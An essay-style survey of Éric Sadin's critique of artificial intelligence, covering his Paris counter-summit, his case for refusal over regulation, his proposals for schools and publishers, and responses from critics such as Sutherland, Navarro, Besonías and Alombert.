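According to an announcement in Nouvel Hay (2025), which credits Sadin as its source, the event was to feature about twenty speakers, including teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing artists, actors and makers of animated films. Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, and the actor Vincent Elbaz were also due to attend. The themes were the environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice, according to a statement by Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' organisations. Nineteen organisations signed the statement, representing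 sculptors, scriptwriters and game designers, among others. They opposed the plundering of creative works, insecure work and the impoverishment of culture.

Before the event, Sadin explained the thinking behind it in an article for Green Left. He wanted people to describe what AI had already done to their work, because he thought the public had heard enough from engineers and entrepreneurs, who had a stake in the technology they were assessing. Literary translators, for instance, could report that publishers now paid them less to correct machine translations. He also wanted each profession to draw up a charter of minimum demands, nationally and internationally. He wrote that people in Mexico City, Berlin and Tokyo had already asked him to support similar events.

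The musician Bertrand Burgalat interviewed him for the magazine *Technikart* that month and called the event a delightful fringe to the official summit. L'Échappée quotes the passage in its press sheet. In October, Sadin told Libération that the day had drawn a crowd and was the first of its kind in the world. But he admitted that the momentum had collapsed afterwards like a soufflé, and he didn't mention any charter coming out of it.

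### Why he wants refusal instead of regulation

One chapter of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* is titled "The great illusion of regulation". Sadin explains part of his reasoning in the Green Left article, where he says politicians use the promise of regulation to reassure people while speeding up automation. He also says that most lawmakers are dazzled by digital innovation and that lobbyists constantly pressure them.

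He also thinks some rules concede too much even if they work. Before the Paris summit, organisations that collect royalties demanded that AI companies pay for the works they use. Sadin objected that anyone who asks for payment implicitly accepts the aim of giving machines creative abilities. He would have preferred an outright ban, and complains in the book that political leaders did not call for one on 1 December 2022.

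But the same lawmakers would have to pass a ban. If lobbyists can weaken a rule on royalties, they will surely fight harder against a ban. Sadin's distrust of governments makes more sense as a reason to act without them than to seek a ban, and most of his practical proposals do rely on professions, employers and individuals.

L'Échappée's press sheet also lists a final chapter called "For a Luddism of our time", which does not appear on the contents page of the Spanish edition. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s because employers were using them to cut wages and degrade skilled work. None of Sadin's known proposals involves breaking machines, and he praises William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, for defending crafts in which people could develop their talents. Sadin's Luddism therefore seems to mean workers refusing to use tools that would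 take over the skilled part of their jobs.

He told Libération that the book ends with a practical guide containing seven non-negotiable demands and seven kinds of action. He gave people two or three years from October 2025 to make themselves heard before automation became too entrenched to reverse. The deadline follows from his belief that people almost never recover an ability once they have given it up. But that belief also makes success look unlikely, since hundreds of millions of people had adopted chatbots before he published the guide.

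### Keeping generative AI out of schools

Sadin took the book to South America in November 2026. He was the international guest at a colloquium at the Fundación Andreani in Buenos Aires, where, according to *La Nación* (2026), he attacked a generation of adults who "abandon" their children to generative AI. *Página/12* (2026) quotes him as saying, in a talk at the city's El Picadero theatre, that governments and schools should have banned generative AI from the classroom, because children are growing up unable to write or speak in their own name.

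His reason is that writing helps to form thought. A pupil who writes an essay has to find out what she thinks, put it in order and notice where it fails. If ChatGPT writes the essay, she does none of this. Sadin says that many pupils have already given up writing and their teachers no longer see the point of their work.

Evidence from schools supports him on this use. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This is a good reason to stop pupils from having AI write their essays, but a weaker reason to ban an AI tutor that asks them questions. With so few usable studies, nobody can yet say much about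 how years of use affect a child's writing.

Some school authorities have moved closer to his position. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* But a classroom ban does little about homework, where Sadin sees much of the damage.

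### Anticapitalists and authors

At El Picadero Sadin also said that anticapitalists contradict themselves by using ChatGPT. In *Perfil* he said the same of people who refuse to fly but use ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had planned to show a diagram of AI's environmental impact at the counter-summit. His criticism of users fits his view that they belong to the coalition behind AI, because their subscriptions pay for it.

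This is a rather strict test of consistency. Anticapitalists also buy food from supermarket chains, and few people call them hypocrites for it. Sadin could reply that people have to eat but don't have to use a chatbot. That is a good answer for someone who uses one to write a birthday message, but not for an employee whose manager requires it.

In the *Perfil* interview he also criticised the "agentic state" planned by Argentina's president, Javier Milei (agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). He contrasted it with what he considers the Argentines' greatest quality, a passion for other people. He was then due in Chile. El Mostrador's *Filósofo francés Éric Sadin dará conferencia gratuita sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) announced that he would give a free lecture at the University of Chile in Santiago on 9 November.

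His most detailed proposal came a few weeks later, at the Guadalajara book fair in Mexico. Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026) describes a "Guadalajara appeal" with four measures. Publishers would invest jointly in software to detect artificial text, forbid authors by contract from using such text, certify that their books were written by humans, and give the same guarantees for translations of literature and the humanities. Qué!'s *Éric Sadin sentencia en la FIL de Guadalajara* (2026) adds that the certificate would be a seal on the cover. Sadin also wants an international guild of "free and living" authors that would meet annually. He warned that authors could otherwise disappear in the early 2030s.

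Publishers could adopt these measures without waiting for a parliament, which suits his distrust of regulation. Enforcing them would be harder, because detection software makes mistakes and a false accusation could ruin an honest writer. The seal would therefore depend largely on the author's word.

Surprisingly, Sadin makes an exception for authors who use AI for research but not for writing. Research also requires intellectual faculties, because authors must decide what to read, what to believe and what to leave out. An anticapitalist novelist who used AI this way would also be contradicting herself under the rule Sadin had laid down in Buenos Aires a month earlier.

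## How influential is he, and what do his critics say?

Sadin may be the best-known French critic of AI, but there is little evidence for ranking him first. The nearest thing to a measurement is a study of what the name "Silicon Valley" meant to French journalists and politicians. In *A contemporary history of Silicon Valley as global heterotopia*, Jones and Sudlow (2022) searched 381 million words from France's six most widely circulated daily newspapers, covering 2014 to 2019, and found the name 6,197 times.

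The name "Silicon Valley" mostly meant success. One journalist described Poland as the Silicon Valley of household appliances, another called the Vosges the Silicon Valley of the French wood industry, and politicians used the name only for a desirable future. Critics were rare, and Sadin appeared to be the most outspoken and frequently cited.

That ranking rests on nine articles published from 2016 to 2018 in *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Libération* and *La Croix*, papers with quite different politics. Nine articles were enough to put him first only because the field was very small, and the study's newspaper coverage ends three years before ChatGPT. The press interviewed Sadin but did not adopt his vocabulary. Jones and Sudlow found only one other writer who had coined a word from "silicon", as he did with "silicolonisation".

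The field has since become crowded. Sébastien Navarro, who reviewed *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* for À contretemps in January 2026, searched a bookshop's website for "intelligence artificielle" and got 750 titles. *Notes for a philosophy at the age of artificial intelligences* (Labourdette, 2026) sorts the thinkers in the current debate into five families and puts Sadin in the first, as one of several political critics. Labourdette finds him "excessively dark" but thinks that Sadin and the other political critics describe real phenomena.

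The publisher L'Échappée makes a stronger case, telling booksellers in its sales sheet for Sadin's 2025 book that each of his earlier books with the firm sold more than 15,000 copies. If so, the five books sold more than 75,000 copies in total, a very good result for critical essays from a small press. But the firm wrote the sheet to persuade shops to order copies, and it gives no figures for individual titles.

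It also quotes nine admiring passages from the press and no critical ones. In one, Burgalat, who interviewed Sadin for *Technikart*, writes that Sadin advises governments and heads of state abroad, but doesn't name any.

### Readers in Spanish and English

Four of the nine passages come from newspapers in Spain, Argentina and Uruguay. They include the most flattering of the nine, in which *El Mundo* calls him the king of the technocritics. *Clarín*, in Buenos Aires, reported in 2022 that he filled auditoriums and that students were writing theses about him.

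Sadin's influence in the Spanish-speaking world is better documented. Caja Negra, in Buenos Aires, published three of his books in Spanish between 2017 and 2020, and according to the introduction to Carmona's interview, Argentine critics and readers responded enthusiastically to the first two. Sutherland confirms that scholars writing in Spanish cite him heavily. Pizarro Contreras, at the University of Chile, published a 26-page journal article on Sadin's philosophy of technology.

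Some of the praise, though, is repeated from one author's note to another. Pizarro Contreras introduces Sadin as one of today's most renowned figures in research on subjectivity and technology, and CCCB Lab uses almost the same words on its author page. One probably borrowed from the other, or both from a publisher's biography.

Sadin is almost unknown in English. Sutherland found only one earlier substantial discussion of his work, Mark Hansen's treatment of *La Société de l'anticipation* in *Feed-Forward* (2015). Sutherland doesn't explain the neglect, but he mentions that humanities scholars in the English-speaking world have long distrusted "humanism", the belief in a free and sovereign human subject. Sadin openly defends that belief, which probably contributed to the neglect.

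### An ideal nobody can meet

Sutherland shares some of this distrust. In his reading, Sadin measures technology against a person who judges freely, controls their own actions and develops every faculty to the full. Because nobody has ever lived like that, any tool, institution or policy can look like an obstacle, almost regardless of what it does. The standard also weakens Sadin's claim that AI is an unprecedented threat, because a library catalogue would also fail that standard.

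Sutherland thinks the humanities in particular should avoid this defence. If critical thinking is an innate gift that no machine can match, its defenders never have to explain how people acquire it or why they shouldn't hand it over to software. He would prefer the humanities to explain what they teach and what good it does.

In 2009, Sadin called thinkers including Plato, Rousseau, Heidegger and Guy Debord naive for appealing to an uncorrupted "human", but his later books make the same appeal.

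Still, his better arguments don't depend on an unchanging human nature. When he says that pupils who never write essays will not learn to order their thoughts, he assumes only that people acquire skills by practising them.

Sadin also recognizes that an artificial device can make someone freer. He opened an article for the Latin American journal *Nueva Sociedad* with the Oulipo, a group of writers who set themselves strict formal rules, and with Georges Perec, who wrote a novel without the letter *e*. He credits such rules with producing original forms and liberating the writer's language. But he lacks a general account of why some devices strengthen a human ability while others replace it.

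### Too many turning points

Sutherland also complains that Sadin applies the phrase "for the first time in history" to so many things that readers cannot tell what is distinctive about the present.

The titles and dates support this criticism. Sadin put the words "anthropological rupture" in the subtitle of his 2011 book. According to Navarro, Sadin denied in 2018 that AI was such a rupture. In 2025, L'Échappée advertised his new book as an analysis of the anthropological rupture now under way. He has also treated the launches of the iPhone and ChatGPT as each marking a decisive day for humanity.

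Sadin could answer that a long process has several stages, and that someone reporting on it as it happens will keep finding new ones. In 2016 he described himself as a whistle-blower who gathers "scattered and convergent signs". That answer would justify giving many dates, but not presenting each one as unique.

### Believing the industry

Sutherland says Sadin despises Silicon Valley's rhetoric but believes a remarkable amount of it, and thinks he ends up confirming the industry's own account of its power. In the 2018 book, Sadin describes an "implacable alliance" of industry, politicians and academics, and systems meant to manage almost every part of society without fault. Sutherland sees companies with competing and often cynical motives, and doubts that they follow any single principle.

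Sadin has two good replies. Alētheic power comes from people's trust, so it can grow even if the machines work less well than their makers claim. The coalition of interests he described to Libération in 2025 is also looser than the alliance of 2018. He called it childish to blame only the "big bad wolves" of tech, and groups can support AI for different reasons without sharing a plan.

Doubting the industry has its own risks, too. Less than a year after Sutherland's article came out, an AI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture.

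Sutherland thinks events have largely justified Sadin's pessimism, and he distances himself from two writers who enjoy the technology more. One is Grégory Chatonsky, the artist who contributed to Sadin's journal around 2000. In 2024, Chatonsky and Yves Citton defended pleasures in generative AI that "neither the technocritical pastors nor humanist priests will ever understand".

### More declamation than argument

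Thibault Le Texier reviewed Sadin in the journal *Quaderni* in 2014–2015, before Sadin published most of his books on AI. Sutherland quotes Le Texier's verdict that Sadin is "more declamatory than argumentative" and that his books resemble science fiction more than a rigorous analysis of things anyone can observe. Ouellet accepts Sadin's diagnosis of the "tyrant individual" but calls his prose pretentious and bombastic, and recommends a different author to readers who want to avoid it. Sadin says he cares about "precision, clarity, and elegance of language".

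Sutherland finds the charge hard to deny, but he says academics often make it against anyone who philosophises about technology without doing fieldwork, sometimes only to protect their own discipline. He also finds Sadin far more concrete than Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio, the French theorists whom English-speaking media scholars read most eagerly in earlier decades.

A book about people consulting talking machines for advice arguably sounds less like science fiction now than it did in 2014, though a forecast can come true even when the reasoning behind it was poor. The workers' testimony at Sadin's counter-summit is a more useful answer because it can show that a harm exists, but finding out how common that harm is requires counting cases.

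### Refusal without politics

David Forest objected to Sadin's remedy in the French law journal *Dalloz IP/IT* in 2019. According to Sutherland, Forest argued that Sadin leaves everyone concerned to "conduct their own affairs", and so accidentally returns to the anti-political outlook of the technology companies. Those companies also tell people to solve their problems without waiting for governments.

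Sadin answers part of this in his own texts. He meant the acts of refusal in his 2018 book to be collective as well as individual. Sutherland compares them to the struggles of the Luddites and considers them more serious than the small symbolic gestures that English-speaking media scholars used to celebrate as "resistance". Since Forest wrote, Sadin has also proposed publicly funded collectives and professional charters. A charter for translators, for example, is political even if no parliament votes on it.

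Ouellet's criticism is harder to answer because it takes the collectives into account. He asks how Sadin can rebuild a society with the "tyrant individuals" of his previous book, who have already seceded from it.

Ouellet also notes that Sadin's analysis leaves out social classes, as if the collectives would form through goodwill and never come into conflict. He thinks only the nation-state has enough power to confront global technology companies.

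Sadin's best answer may be the professions. Dubbing actors already share an employer, a grievance and often a union, so they can act together without first becoming less self-absorbed. But this answer covers only people in organised occupations. It leaves out teenagers alone with a chatbot, who worry him at least as much.

### Two readers of the 2025 book

Navarro's review in *À contretemps* is sympathetic to Sadin and rather ruder about AI than Sadin is. He admires the "panache" of Sadin's invented concepts and adds an example of his own. A man who looks after the green spaces in Navarro's village was happily planning the information panels for a new arboretum until his boss told him to drop it because AI would do the job faster and better. The man lost the part of his work that he was looking forward to. This is close to what Sadin means when he says people are giving up their faculties,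 although in this case the boss made the decision.

Navarro has two reservations. He senses that Sadin no longer quite believes in the demands at the end of the book. He also thinks Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past. He notes that the old chalk-and-blackboard schoolroom taught obedience as well as critical thought. Some teachers in the Third Republic had boys drill with rulers in place of rifles, and those boys' names are now on the war memorials. Navarro forgives Sadin for idealising the past, but Sutherland found much the same weakness.

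In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round* (2026), Ramón Besonías, a teacher who blogs in Spanish, complains that Sadin leaves out what technology has done for medicine, hygiene, food and work. Without that progress, he suggests, a Sadin born into a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine instead of writing philosophy. He calls the picture of AI in Sadin's book Manichean and paralysing because it casts people as passive victims. He writes that the teenagers in his own classroom who seem stupefied by their phones pay attention when a lesson gives them a reason to.

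Sadin acknowledges some benefits, but he treats industrial workers' gains as compensation for a loss, which is a reasonable description of paid holidays but much less convincing for vaccines.

Sadin also counts users as part of the coalition behind AI, not as mere victims, and wants them to stop being "passive spectators". The example of the mine also proves less than Besonías thinks, because machines that spared people exhausting labour may have been worth having even if machines that write their letters are not.

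Sadin and Besonías agree on more than the tone suggests. Besonías accepts that convenience wears away some abilities, and he says technology always both relieves and binds people. He concludes that people must learn to live with both effects.

### Anne Alombert and the better machine

The philosopher Anne Alombert, a former member of France's National Digital Council, also thinks technology both helps and harms, but she wants to change the machines. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) discusses her use of the Greek word *pharmakon*, a drug that can cure or poison. She takes the idea from Bernard Stiegler, who wrote for Sadin's journal. Stiegler took it from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates asks what writing will do to memory.

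Alombert criticizes ChatGPT almost as harshly as Sadin does. She calls the business model behind today's generative AI "intrinsically toxic". She fears that chatbots will make language uniform, and that companies profit from users' attachment to these chatbots. She also expects people to stop believing any image or document, even genuine ones. In *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert (2025) objects, as Sadin does, to the term "artificial intelligence", because it attributes mental abilities to machines.

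Sadin and Alombert disagree about what a human being is. Sadin believes that people have natural faculties, which machines are taking over. Alombert thinks that intelligence has never been purely human, because people have thought with the help of tools since they first cut flint. She does believe that humans have a special ability to break with automatic behaviour and do something improbable. But in her view they exercise it through writing, libraries and other artificial supports, so the important question is how each support affects the mind that uses it.

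This gives Alombert a way to tell good devices from bad ones, which Sadin lacks. She helped develop a tool that transcribes videos and lets a researcher jump to the moment someone says a particular word. It uses AI, but the researcher still has to watch, compare and interpret. A chatbot that supplies a finished answer without sources cuts that work short. Alombert insists that the difference lies in the design and financing of the two systems as well as their use. Sadin might approve of her tool, since he allows authors to use AI for research.

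In practice, Sadin and Alombert disagree most clearly about money and law. Alombert and the economist Gaël Giraud have suggested that AI companies pay into a common fund to support good writing and collaborative platforms such as Wikipedia. Sadin objects even to royalties. Alombert would also like rules against chatbots that say "I", and a right for users to choose how a chatbot addresses them. Sadin considers regulation an illusion and would rather people refused to use chatbots.

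Other French researchers are looking for similar alternatives. EUR ArTeC (2026) announced a collective volume on AI intended to find a way between "blind fascination" and "irrational rejection". The listed contributors include Alombert, Chatonsky and Citton, but not Sadin, who would presumably dispute that his own rejection of AI is irrational.

Alombert has the better theory, but putting it into practice requires someone to build the alternatives and persuade people to use them. Apart from Wikipedia, most of the platforms she recommends are tiny compared with ChatGPT. A publisher or school that agrees with Sadin can refuse to use chatbots now, without waiting for better ones.
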